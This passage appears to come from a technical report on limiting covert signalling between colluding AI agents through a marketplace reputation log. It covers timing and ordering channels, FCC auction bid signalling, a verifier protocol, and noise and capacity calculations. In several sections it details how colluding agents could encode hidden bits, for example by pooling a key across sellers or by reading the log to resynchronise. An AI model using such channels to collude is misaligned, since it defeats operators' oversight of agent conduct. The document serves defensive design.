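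A norm that only counts defections doesn't need the buyer's standing. Clark and colleagues show that such a norm can't sustain cooperation in the donation game, but in a market where it does work, the operator could remove much more. Agents need to know only whether a partner's count is still below the tolerance K, and this changes at most once. An agent that stays exactly 100 rounds therefore has 101 possible histories, so it could send at most 6.7 bits in its whole life instead of 100.

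### Timing

The minute of posting carries more bits than any other field in the marketplace log, and deleting it isn't enough if the log is live, because a colluder can watch when each entry arrives. To prevent this, the operator has to collect entries and release them at set times. Hourly releases hide the minute, but a seller with eight hours to finish a job can still choose the hour, which gives it 3 bits. Daily releases remove those bits if every job has to be finished on the day it starts.

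The order of entries within a batch can also carry hidden bits. If entries appear in order of arrival, ten colluding sellers could arrange theirs in about 3.6 million ways, enough to encode 21.8 bits. Sorting the batch by seller name removes this choice.

Delay on its own removes no bits. If every entry appears exactly 24 hours late, one posted at 38 minutes past the hour still appears at 38 minutes past, so the hidden message arrives intact a day later. Delay helps only against collusion that depends on quick replies.

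It also has a cost, because a seller may leave before its good rating does it any good. The following calculation is new. It keeps the assumptions behind the subsampling floor, except that the operator publishes every sale d rounds late. The rating from a sale then affects one purchase, 1 + d rounds later, and the seller is still there with probability w^(1+d). Helping a good buyer pays when

w^(1+d)·b > c.

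With w = 0.99 and b/c = 3, the operator can wait up to 108 rounds, slightly longer than an average agent's life. The limit falls to 9 rounds with w = 0.9 and 3 with w = 0.8. These limits are generous because agents in the model don't know when they will leave. An agent that does know can cheat its last 1 + d buyers without penalty, so a real operator should keep the delay much shorter.

Batching creates another problem when a new rating doesn't depend on the old one, as under simple standing and stern judging. If a batch covers ten rounds and the operator publishes each seller's latest rating, only the tenth sale counts, so the seller can refuse its first nine buyers without affecting its published rating. The operator can prevent this by waiting until the batch closes, then publishing the rating for one of the seller's ten sales, picked at random. Each sale then has a one in ten chance of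 counting, but the published rating lasts ten rounds, which compensates for the lower chance. Kim and Murase found the same compensation for missing entries under the carry-forward rule.

In the marketplace, the expected return on checking the first job in a ten-round batch would be 2.59, compared with 2.97 if the operator published every rating immediately. Both are well above the cost of 1. A colluding seller would get one published rating every ten rounds instead of one every round. By the same calculation, an honest check on the first job would still be worthwhile in batches of up to 74 rounds.

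### Trailing digits in the US spectrum auctions

In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to remove a hidden channel from a public record that its users still needed. The FCC began auctioning licences for radio frequencies in 1994, offering many at once and taking bids in rounds. After each round it published every bid with the bidder's name. Bidders typed their bids in whole dollars, so on a bid of several hundred thousand dollars they could choose the last three digits at almost no cost. Three digits can take 1,000 values, so they can carry about 10 bits.

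*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and covered 493 numbered markets, so three digits were enough to name any market. Two phone companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's number, for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the high bidder since round 24 at $287,000. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 and then bid for Rochester again. In round 64, US West bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378, again ending in Rochester's number, for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets. McLeod didn't bid for Rochester again.

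Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for cases in which a bidder that had just lost a licence to a rival suddenly bid on something the rival held. They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with market numbers in the digits and 14 without. Flagging every bid that ended in a market number would have produced false positives, because some bidders used the last digits as a signature. NorthCoast, for example, ended many of its bids with 011 and did not mean market 11.

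Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three frequency blocks they paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. It isn't clear how much of this gap was due to signalling. Sprint, which didn't signal, paid far more than anyone else, and without it the other bidders' average falls to $3.58. The regressions put the direct loss on licences won by signalling at only $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect the threat of retaliation also kept prices down where nobody retaliated, but stress that their evidence is circumstantial.

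The FCC responded by preventing bidders from choosing the digits. It announced new procedures for its Auction 16 in 1997, and the trade paper RCR Wireless reported that bidders would use a "click box" instead of typing in amounts. The commission expected this to end signalling by trailing digits. It also expected the change to end typing errors, which had led some bidders to add an extra zero and bid ten times what they intended.

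*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compared four large auctions with different rules. Two of them, held in 2000–01 and 2006, gave bidders a menu of nine amounts per licence, from the minimum acceptable bid to an amount typically 80% to 90% above the standing bid. Nine amounts can carry 3.2 bits, but moving up the menu costs a bidder a substantial share of the price instead of a few dollars. About 99% of bids in these two auctions were for the minimum, compared with only about half in a 1995–96 auction where bidders typed their bids. In the 2006 auction the share was 98.5%, and a bidder matching that pattern could convey at most 0.16 bits per bid through the amount (calculated from that share).

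The click box still let bidders choose which licence to bid on. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid on Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. T-Mobile placed no other bid on Columbia in the auction. If a bidder could bid on any of the 1,122 licences for sale, the choice of licence could carry about 10 bits, roughly as many as the three digits had. Sending a message this way was expensive because the bidder might have to buy the licence.

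Signals of this kind had also worked before the click box. In the 1996–97 auction, the retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that the digits made retaliation much more effective. AT&T used coded digits once, early in the auction, and afterwards retaliated without them.

In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names, publishing only the standing high bid on each licence until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo counted bouts of bidding that looked like retaliation, using several definitions. They found 136 bouts in 2006 and 78 in 2008 on a fairly strict definition, and 38 and 17 on the strictest. Relative to the number of bids, the drop on the fairly strict definition is larger, from 8.4 to 2.1 bouts per thousand (calculated from their totals). Bidders in 2008 often could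 not know who had outbid them, so many of the 78 bouts may be coincidences, and some of the 136 may be too. Bajari and Yeo also warn that the auctions differed in other ways, including the licences on offer and the minimum opening bids.

The phone company MetroPCS opposed hiding bidders' names, arguing that small firms needed to show their lenders who else was bidding as evidence that a licence was worth the price. Cramton, writing on AT&T's behalf, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. An auction can still run without names for a few weeks, because the regulator needs them only at the end. A reputation log needs them throughout, since a rating is useless unless a buyer or seller can look up whose it is. The click box is therefore easier to use in an agent marketplace than anonymity is.

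### Letting a program decide what enters the log

A seller may have several correct ways to fill in an entry even after the operator has fixed its fields. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proposes a protocol, CLBC, designed to leave only one. Agents can write whatever they like, but a message joins the shared transcript only if a small program, the verifier, accepts it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results come from Tailor's own test suite.

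The agent submits an envelope containing its text, metadata, calls to outside tools, timing information and any actions it wants to take. The verifier converts all of this to a canonical form, in which the same content can be written only one way. It sorts the metadata keys, fixes the precision of numbers and puts tool calls in a standard order, so an agent can no longer signal by listing a decision before a priority instead of after it. The verifier also rejects unapproved synonyms, such as a tool called "notify" where the list allows only "report". It sorts delays into coarse buckets to remove small differences.

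Canonical form doesn't help when two acceptable messages differ in meaning. For example, a job that involved translating and editing a text could correctly be labelled "translation" or "editing". CLBC settles such ties with a public random number that the agent doesn't control, such as one from a service that broadcasts random numbers at fixed times. The number must be tied to the transcript so far, or the agent could keep drawing new numbers until one picked the label it wanted. The agent must then supply a cryptographic proof, or a certificate from secure hardware, that it followed the rules. Each message also contains a digest of the earlier transcript, so if anyone changed an accepted message, later digests would no longer match.

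Tailor derives an upper bound on what can still leak. Let S be the secret that a colluder wants to pass on, T the transcript of accepted messages, A the information that the job legitimately requires and P the public random numbers. For message t, let Z_t be its content in the restricted form that the verifier allows, and let H_t stand for A, P and all earlier messages. The allowance r_t covers whatever the verifier doesn't control, including leaks through timing, tools, wording and the environment. Then

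I(S; T | A, P) ≤ Σ I(S; Z_t | H_t) + Σ r_t.

The left-hand side is what the transcript reveals about the secret beyond what A and P already reveal. To prove the bound, Tailor splits this leak into one part per message. Given H_t, an accepted message is completely determined by its restricted content and the uncontrolled leftovers, so it can't reveal more than those two together. The leftovers reveal at most r_t by assumption. This last step is the weakest, because the operator has to estimate r_t. If the timing of messages carries more information than the operator allowed for, the bound fails.

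A second theorem covers colluders that adapt their code as they go. If message t leaks at most b_t bits, given everything before it, the whole transcript leaks at most the sum of the b_t. In the marketplace, 100 entries of 1 bit each therefore can't convey more than 100 bits.

The leak also has a lower bound. If M valid alternatives remain, and the colluders can use all of them equally often and read them with almost no errors, the leak is at least log₂ M bits per message, apart from the effect of those errors. For example, an agent that can choose freely among 16 labels can send 4 bits, however carefully the verifier checks the formatting. A public tie-break cuts M to 1 for the label, but M stays at 2 for the outcome because the outcome has to depend on what the seller did.

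Tailor's last result connects leakage with usefulness. For a required level of utility U, let L_min(U) be the smallest leak through the restricted content that any protocol with that utility can achieve. A CLBC system that reaches U then leaks at most

L_min(U) + ε_model + ε_res,

where ε_model is how far the system's own restricted content falls short of the best possible, and ε_res is the sum of the allowances r_t. This is the upper bound rewritten, because Tailor defines ε_model as the gap that makes the two agree. It is useful for telling whether a leak comes from badly designed content rules or from channels the verifier misses, but it gives no way to calculate L_min(U).

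The frontier resembles the designer's task of minimizing C(W) while staying above the reputation floor. However, utility in Tailor's paper combines task completion, correct formatting and compliance with policy, and the experiments didn't involve ratings. For an agent log, utility would instead have to measure whether each agent still does better by following the norm.

In the strict tests, which used synthetic tasks and deterministic controls, utility never fell below 0.886. A program trained to guess the secret from the transcript did no better than always guessing the most common value, and the estimated mutual information was 0.0636 bits. With two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the lowest utility was 0.434. The program's success rate exceeded the blind guess by 0.345 on negotiation and planning tasks but by only 0.024 on summaries. This fits the lower bound, since a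 plan leaves more valid alternatives than a summary. Tailor also ran an attacker that searched for better codes. The program's advantage stayed at or below 0.05, but the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits. That equals log₂ 6, the capacity of one free choice among six options, so 0.0636 bits should not be taken as a general limit.

The comparison with simpler defences is more encouraging for a marketplace operator, because it suggests that fixing the form of an entry may achieve much of the reduction in covert signalling by itself. When the experiment only recorded messages for later audit, the guessing program's advantage was 0.315, the same as with no defence. When it enforced a fixed schema without proofs, the average advantage was zero and utility was 0.900, though this is hard to reconcile with the 0.345 on negotiation and planning.

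Proofs account for most of the delay. When every message had a proof, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per turn. When only every sixth message had one, the median delay for the other five was 0.3 milliseconds. Either schedule would be fast enough for a log that the operator releases once a day.

Tailor also describes a spot check that would suit an operator that publishes only ratings and keeps the entries private. An outside party picks m accepted records at random and demands the evidence for them. If a fraction f of records is invalid, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^m. If 5% of records are invalid, checking 50 would catch at least one about 92% of the time.

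## Adding noise and dropping entries

After coarsening, sellers still choose freely whether to help, and the operator can't remove that choice. It gives a colluder 1 bit per entry. The operator can reduce this by making the published rating less dependable. At the point where cooperation in the marketplace is about to fail, the log can still carry 0.33 hidden bits per entry if it blanks out ratings, 0.08 if it flips them, and 0.005 if it drops entries and carries old ratings forward.

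These figures are new calculations that combine standard capacity formulas with the conditions for cooperation. Nobody has checked the figures against a real log.

### What one noisy entry can carry

The formulas use the binary entropy function,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

**Flipped ratings.** Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, treat a flip as a random disturbance Z added to the sender's choice X, so that the reader sees X + Z. Then

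I(X; X + Z) = H(X + Z) − H(Z) ≤ 1 − h(μ).

If each rating is flipped with probability μ, a colluder can send at most 1 − h(μ) bits per rating, where h is the binary entropy function. This capacity is 0.71 bits at μ = 0.05 and 0.28 bits at μ = 0.20.

If entries are dropped and readers can see where, the capacity is q, because each bit arrives intact unless its entry is dropped. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that a sender couldn't exceed this rate even if it knew in advance which entries would be dropped. The capacity is also at most q under the carry-forward rule, because anyone who has a log with marked gaps can produce the carry-forward log by filling each gap with the last published rating.

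**Forgiven refusals.** The operator could record a refusal as help with probability ε and leave genuine help alone. This amounts to adding perception errors on purpose. The capacity is

log₂(1 + (1 − ε)ε^(ε/(1−ε))).

A bad rating now proves that the seller refused a good buyer, while a good rating can appear whether or not the seller refused. Since only refusals are unreliable signals, a colluder does best by refusing less than half the time. With ε = 2/3, the best share of refusals is about 39%. Polyanskiy and Wu show that this share approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as ε approaches 1.

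*An Overview of Capacity Results for Synchronization Channels* (Cheraghchi and Ribeiro, 2019) describes a result called the strong converse for channels such as these. If a sender tries to exceed the channel's capacity, the probability of a decoding error approaches 1 as the message gets longer.

Accidental errors in the log also lower the capacity for covert signalling, but the operator shouldn't count on them, because a colluder can make its signals clearer by working more carefully than an honest seller does.

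### Capacity at the reputation floor

The operator can find the smallest leak that each method allows by setting the noise to the highest level at which cooperation survives and calculating the capacity there. With b/c = 3, cooperation survives flip probabilities up to μ = 1/3, where the capacity is 1 − h(1/3) = 0.082 bits. The next table gives the results for other values of b/c, assuming simple standing or stern judging, one kind of inaccuracy at a time, and agents that never leave.

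| b/c | Flipped ratings | Forgiven refusals | Withheld ratings, unknown rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.322 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.100 |

The carry-forward rule has no column of its own because its floor depends on how long agents stay.

All the leaks shrink as b/c rises, because a more valuable exchange tolerates more noise. But the leak from flipped ratings shrinks much faster. Between b/c = 2 and b/c = 10, it falls by a factor of 26, while the leak under the unknown rule falls by a factor of 5.

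The difference arises because incentives and hidden messages depend differently on the gap between the chance of a good rating after helping and the chance after refusing. Halving the gap halves an honest seller's incentive. But a reader of hidden messages has to infer the seller's choice from the rating, and when the gap is small, each rating is very weak evidence of that choice. The capacity under flips is then about 0.72 times the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the capacity to about a quarter. Under the unknown rule, every rating that appears is perfectly reliable, which helps a colluder. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro likewise note that flips are harder to decode from than deletions.

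If a rating affects only one later purchase and agents don't use costly punishment, no other way of randomizing the log leaks less than flipping. Let V be the largest difference that helping, instead of refusing, can make to the probability of any published result. Helping raises the seller's expected gain from its next purchase by at most V·b, so V must be at least c/b. Now suppose a colluder helps or refuses with equal probability. A reader that guesses which it did will be wrong with probability (1 − V)/2 at best. Because h is concave, the reader's remaining uncertainty is at most h((1 − V)/2), so at least 1 − h((1 − V)/2) bits get through. Setting V = c/b gives exactly the figures for flipped ratings in the table.

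With flipping at μ = 1/3, sellers refuse a third of all requests, which the table doesn't show. If refusals are forgiven instead, an honest seller never gets a bad rating, so sellers would grant every request. An operator that cares about the volume of help might therefore accept 0.199 bits instead of 0.082.

The leak also depends on the norm. Under stern judging, a seller can earn either rating from any buyer. Under simple standing, a seller that meets a bad buyer deserves a good rating whatever it does, so a colluder can't use that sale to signal. At μ = 1/3, this removes a third of its opportunities and cuts the capacity to at most 0.054 bits per entry. Glynatsi and colleagues found that agents lose more by deviating under stern judging, so the operator has to weigh that norm's stronger incentives against its larger leak.

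### Hidden bits over a lifetime

An average agent in the marketplace makes 100 sales. The next table shows how many hidden bits it could send over those sales under each design. The last column shows the expected return per unit of cost from helping a good buyer. A return of 1 means the log is exactly at the floor.

| Log | Setting | Hidden bits per lifetime | Return on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
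| All five fields, accurate | No noise | 1,520 | 3 |
| Outcome only, accurate | No noise | 100 | 3 |
| Withheld ratings, unknown rule | q = 1/3 | 33 | 1 |
| Withheld ratings, unknown rule | q = 2/3 | 67 | 2 |
| Flipped ratings | μ = 1/3 | 8 | 1 |
| Flipped ratings | μ = 1/6 | 35 | 2 |
| Dropped entries, carry-forward rule | q = 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dropped entries, carry-forward rule | q = 0.02 | 2 | 2 |

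The rows with a return of 1 have no safety margin. A seller there is indifferent between helping and refusing, so a small rise in the cost of a check would end cooperation. The rows with a return of 2 are closer to what an operator could use. At a return of 2, flipped ratings leak four times as much as at a return of 1, because the capacity grows with the square of the gap, while the carry-forward rule still leaks only 2 bits.

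The carry-forward rule does so well because it compensates honest sellers but not colluders. Kim and Murase showed that when the operator updates a rating less often, the rating lasts longer and so is worth more to its holder. But a colluder gets one bit from a published rating whether it lasts for one round or 200.

Adding flips to the carry-forward rule gains little. The combined capacity is q(1 − h(μ)), but the operator must publish more ratings when they are noisier. At the floor, the best combination is about μ = 0.2 with q = 0.013. It leaks 0.35 bits per lifetime instead of 0.5, but sellers would then refuse a fifth of all requests.

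None of these designs reliably blocks a yes-or-no message, because a seller can repeat a single bit by making the same choice in every round. With ratings flipped at μ = 1/3, a reader that takes the majority of 99 ratings would misread the bit less than once in a thousand times. When entries are dropped so that each sale appears with probability q = 0.005, the chance that at least one of 100 sales appears is 39%. At q = 0.02 it is 87%. The carry-forward rule is therefore much better at keeping long secrets from leaking than at blocking short signals, and Schroeder de Witt's warning about how much harm a single bit can do still applies.

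Colluders can also pool their entries. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the capacities of separate uses add up when the noise in each use is independent. Sellers that share a 128-bit encryption key could therefore each leak part of it. At the floor, leaking the whole key would take about 4 sellers' lifetimes under the unknown rule, 16 with flipped ratings, and 250 with dropped entries and the carry-forward rule. At the safer setting of q = 0.02, it would take about 63. An operator that sets a limit per agent also has to consider how many agents might be colluding.

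The figure of 16 sellers is slightly optimistic from the colluders' point of view, because codes of limited length can't reach full capacity. Polyanskiy and Wu give an approximation for the number of bits that n entries can carry,

nC − z√(nV*),

where V* measures how much the information varies from one entry to the next and z depends on the failure rate that the sender accepts. At μ = 1/3, V* is 0.22. For a failure rate of 1%, z is 2.33, and the key needs about 2,200 entries, or 22 sellers. For one seller with 100 entries, the correction is 11 bits, which is more than the 8 bits it is supposed to correct. The approximation is too crude to use at that length, but it does suggest that a lone seller would send far fewer than 8 bits reliably. Groups lose proportionally less, so pooling makes each member more effective.

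### Hiding the gaps

The operator could also conceal which entries it dropped by publishing each seller's entries as a list without dates or round numbers. A reader would see a shorter list and wouldn't know which sale each rating came from. Information theorists call this a deletion channel. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro report that nobody knows its exact capacity, although the capacity with marked gaps has been known for more than 70 years. Hiding the gaps can't raise the capacity above q, since a reader who can see the gaps could ignore them.

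When the operator drops nearly every entry, hiding the gaps might cut the leak by more than half. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Channels with Synchronization Errors* (2011) puts the capacity at no more than 0.4143q as the drop rate approaches 1.

One reason a marketplace operator shouldn't rely on this saving is that the limit applies to long messages, and sellers don't stay long. A seller that repeats one choice for 100 rounds at q = 0.005 successfully communicates one bit 39% of the time, because the reader doesn't need to know which sale the rating came from. The average is therefore 0.39 bits, not far below the 0.5 available with marked gaps.

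The seller can also read the log. It can repeat a choice until a new entry appears in its list, then move on to the next bit. The reader reads down the list, and the colluders recover the full rate q. The operator can prevent this by releasing entries in large batches, so that the seller learns too late which sales appeared. Under the carry-forward rule, hiding the gaps does not hurt honest agents, because the norm uses only the current rating.

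### Identifying a seller that always refuses

The reputation floor marks the point where incentives stop working, but some sellers may not respond to incentives at all. A faulty or malicious seller might refuse every buyer whatever happens to its rating. Other agents then have to identify it from the log, and flipping ratings worsens the trade-off between limiting hidden messages and identifying such sellers.

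Suppose a reader wants to tell a seller that always helps good buyers from one that always refuses them. Each rating is wrong with probability μ. The chance of a wrong verdict falls roughly as e^(−nD) with the number of entries n, where

D = −ln(2√(μ(1 − μ))).

This is the Chernoff information between the two kinds of seller, a measure that Polyanskiy and Wu derive for telling any two sources of data apart. To bring the chance of error down to δ, the reader needs about ln(1/δ)/D entries. In that many entries, a colluder could send

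[ln(1/δ)/D] × [1 − h(μ)]

hidden bits. The formula for n is accurate for very small δ but overstates the number of entries at δ = 0.01, so the table also gives the exact number needed when the reader takes a majority vote.

| Flip rate μ | Entries needed, by formula | Hidden bits meanwhile | Entries needed, exact | Hidden bits meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3 | 2.1 |
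| 0.10 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.20 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 19 | 3.6 |

According to the formula, the number of hidden bits leaked per identified seller rises towards log₂(1/δ), or 6.6, as μ approaches one half. The exact figures are lower but also rise at first. With more noise, each entry carries fewer hidden bits, but readers need so many more entries to identify a seller that the total leak increases.

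Deterrence gives the opposite result because it works even when no one is sure what the seller did. A small change in the chance of a good rating is enough to deter a seller if the rating is valuable. Identification requires evidence of what the seller did, and a colluder's partner needs the same kind of evidence to read a message, so noise that makes helping and refusing harder to tell apart hinders both identification and covert signalling.

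Dropping entries leaves the number of hidden bits per identified seller unchanged, because the reader needs 1/q times as many sales to identify a seller and each sale carries q times as many bits. But at q = 0.005, a reader would wait 200 sales on average for a single entry, twice as long as an average seller stays in the market. A log this sparse may deter sellers that respond to incentives, but it would rarely expose one that doesn't. To get an accurate entry about each seller every ten sales on average, the operator would need q = 0.1, which would raise the leak from 0.5 to 10 bits per lifetime.

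Readers need fewer entries if they stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Polyanskiy and Wu show that such sequential tests do much better than tests with a fixed number of observations. At μ = 0.25, for example, a reader could stop once one kind of rating leads the other by five. This takes about 10 entries on average instead of 19, and the verdict is wrong in one case in 244. A colluder could send about 1.9 hidden bits over those 10 entries. The operator benefits from the shorter test only if it publishes fewer entries, for instance by publishing a new seller's sales often at first and less often once the seller's conduct is clear.

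### The price of signalling by refusing

To reach full capacity with flipped ratings, a colluder has to refuse half of its good buyers. One that wants to keep its standing will refuse only a small share f. If the log is accurate, its capacity is then h(f). With flipped ratings it is

h(f(1 − μ) + μ(1 − f)) − h(μ).

The expression inside the first h is the chance that the published rating is bad, which happens if the seller refused and the rating did not flip, or if the seller helped and the rating flipped. The formula follows from the identity Polyanskiy and Wu use for flips, H(X + Z) − H(Z). With f = 0.05, the capacity is 0.286 bits per entry in an accurate log and 0.115 bits at μ = 0.1.

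The condition for helping implies that a seller loses (1 − 2μ)b − c when it refuses a good buyer. The next table applies this to a marketplace colluder that refuses 5% of its buyers. Losses are in the same units as the check, and the calculation ignores the small chance that the seller leaves before its next purchase.

| Flip rate μ | Net cost of one refusal | Hidden bits per entry | Cost per hidden bit |
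|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.286 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.115 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.43 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |

Moderate noise increases the seller's loss per hidden bit. Heavy noise reduces it again, because the seller then loses almost nothing by refusing. At the floor, a colluder loses nothing by signalling, so it has no reason to stop at 5% and can use the full 0.082 bits. The designs that leak least per entry are therefore also the ones where colluders lose least per bit. An operator that wants to make this loss large would choose μ of about 0.2, well short of the floor.

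Even a little noise removes an advantage that colluders have in an accurate log. When refusals are rare, their timing carries most of the message, so each one conveys more. A seller that refuses one buyer in 20 conveys 5.7 bits per refusal, and one that refuses one in 100 conveys 8.1. There is no upper limit as refusals become rarer. With noise, readers can't be sure that a bad rating was deliberate, and a refusal can convey no more than

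(1 − 2μ) log₂((1 − μ)/μ)

bits, which is the slope of the noisy capacity at f = 0. At μ = 0.1 the limit is 2.5 bits, so a hidden bit can't cost less than about 0.55.

At μ = 0.1 and f = 0.05, about 11 sellers could leak a 128-bit key over their lifetimes. Each would lose about 7 units, which is still small compared with the roughly 180 that an honest agent gains in 100 rounds. Whether this loss deters them depends on what the key is worth.

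Noise also makes colluders harder to detect. In an accurate log, one bad rating proves that a seller broke the norm. At μ = 0.1, an honest seller gets a bad rating 10% of the time, while a seller that refuses one good buyer in 20 gets one 14% of the time. Telling these two apart with a 1% chance of error takes well over a thousand entries, many times more than the log holds for an average seller. An operator that expelled sellers for bad ratings would have to tolerate at least as many as honest sellers receive by accident.

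In a log that only counts defections, as in the model of Clark and colleagues, a colluder can signal by defecting deliberately and keep its good standing as long as its recorded defections stay below the tolerance K. Suppose the log wrongly records 5% of cooperative acts as defections, and the operator wants at least 99% of honest agents to remain in good standing after 100 rounds. The operator then has to set K = 12. An honest agent receives five false defections on average and can have up to eleven without losing its standing, so a colluder can add about six deliberate ones. Spread over 100 rounds, these can convey up to about 22 bits, even after allowing for the false defections that obscure them. The colluder also gains g each time it defects against a cooperative partner. In an accurate log with K = 1, it would lose its standing the first time it defected.

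## Whether all readers should see the same randomized log

In nearly every case, the operator should publish a single public log rather than a separate copy for each reader. With a single log, the operator draws the random flips once, so a rating flipped to "bad" looks bad to everyone. With separate copies, the operator draws them separately for each reader, so the same agent can look bad to some readers and good to others. If each rating is flipped with probability μ = 1/3, two readers' copies of one entry differ with probability 2μ(1 − μ), or 44%. Colluders then can't be sure that they are all reading the same thing, but neither can honest agents, and this disagreement weakens the incentive to help. Colluders can also remove much of the noise by comparing copies.

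### Public and private assessment

Theorists of indirect reciprocity have studied both arrangements. Under public assessment, everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority that rates the donor after each deal and whose rating the whole population adopts. Under private assessment, each agent forms its own opinion of the others, and two agents may disagree about a third.

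Glynatsi and colleagues call public assessment "a strong idealization" because people often disagree about each other. A marketplace operator can make assessment public by publishing one log for all readers. All the conditions for cooperation worked out so far depend on public assessment.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, cover both public assessment and independent opinions in one model. They write h for the average share of good opinions, and h_G for the probability that one agent thinks well of a third party given that another agent does. Under public assessment, h_G = 1. If opinions are independent, h_G = h. They prove that when opinions are independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it.

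To see why, suppose a seller is deciding whether to help a buyer. Its future income depends on how other agents will judge the decision, which depends on what they think of the buyer. If opinions are independent, the seller can't infer theirs from its own, so the expected reward for helping is the same whether it thinks the buyer is good or bad. If that reward exceeds the cost of helping, the seller should help everybody, and if the reward is smaller, it should help nobody. If the two are equal, the seller is indifferent, as under Generous Scoring, so helping only good buyers is never strictly the best policy. The proof doesn't cover populations that mix several norms, and Murase and Hilbe leave open whether some mixture could be stable.

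This result rules out separate copies for the design that has leaked least so far. On a public log with the carry-forward rule, the operator can drop all but one entry in 200. If it instead sent each entry to each reader with probability q = 0.005, the chance that two readers' latest entries about a seller came from the same sale would be q/(2 − q), or 0.25%, so their opinions would be almost independent. In Murase and Hilbe's model, opinions become independent as the chance of observing an action falls towards one over the number of agents, which is 0.005 in a market with 200 agents.

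### How separate flips affect the norms

Separate flips do less damage than separate drops, because all readers are still judging the same sale. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) modelled this situation in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. Every agent in their model sees every deal, judges it using its own opinion of the recipient, and errs independently. They compared 16 norms in pairs and found that simple standing can be stable but stern judging never can.

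Disagreements between readers spread under stern judging but not under simple standing. Suppose two readers disagree about a buyer and the seller helps it. Under simple standing both readers approve of the seller, because helping always earns a good rating. Under stern judging one approves and the other disapproves, and the same happens if the seller refuses. Errors then build up until every agent, including one that refuses everybody, looks good to half the population, and readers can no longer use the log to tell agents apart.

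Murase and Hilbe find that, when errors are rare, simple standing survives only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is between about 1 and 2. A larger benefit usually makes cooperation easier, but here there is an upper limit because agents see different copies of the log. A seller whose copy shows a bad buyer knows that other agents may see a good one and will mark the seller down for refusing. If a good rating is valuable enough, the seller does better by helping everybody, and then buyers with bad ratings get help too.

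Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report a wider range, which includes b/c = 3 when the error rate is 10%. Their rival strategy approves of everyone but still makes errors, so it refuses some buyers at random. Murase and Hilbe's rival always helps, which a real seller could also do, so their stricter limit is the relevant one for the marketplace.

The operator might reduce the damage by keeping one accurate record to itself. It would rate each seller against the buyer's true standing, then give every reader a separately flipped copy of the result. None of the papers analyses this design, but its limits are easy to derive if agents never leave. Under stern judging, a good rating on the private record is worth (1 − 2μ)b, because the next seller sees only a flipped copy. Helping a buyer that looks good raises the chance of earning that rating by (1 − 2μ)/(1 − 2μ + 2μ²), since the buyer may really be bad.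 Helping therefore pays when

(1 − 2μ)²b/(1 − 2μ + 2μ²) > c.

The table gives the flip rates at which cooperation is stable in the marketplace, where b/c = 3. The last row combines Murase and Hilbe's conditions with the formulas for how opinions change after each deal from *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022). These are new calculations.

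| Design | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| One public log | μ below 0.33 | μ below 0.33 |
| Separate copies, operator rates against its private record | μ from 0.20 to 0.31 | μ below 0.28 |
| Separate copies, each reader judges for itself | μ from 0.22 to 0.25 | Never |

Simple standing now works only between a minimum and a maximum noise level. Below the minimum, good ratings are valuable enough that sellers would rather help everyone than risk refusing a buyer that is actually good. If readers judge for themselves and μ = 1/3, the norm works only for b/c between about 5.0 and 5.3, whereas with a public log it works for any b/c above 3.

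The private record makes stern judging workable again, but a public log is still better. At the highest noise that stern judging tolerates with separate copies, a single colluding reader can get 0.15 bits per entry, compared with a minimum of 0.08 with a public log. Honest agents also lose more trade with separate copies. At μ = 0.25, sellers would grant 62.5% of requests, compared with 75% with a public log.

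### Graded scores

Agents may cope better with disagreement if they keep a score for each partner instead of a good-or-bad label. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents that add one point for each action they approve of and subtract one for each they don't. Scores run from −5 to 5, and an agent counts as good if its score is zero or above. One mistaken judgement therefore rarely changes how an agent treats a well-established partner.

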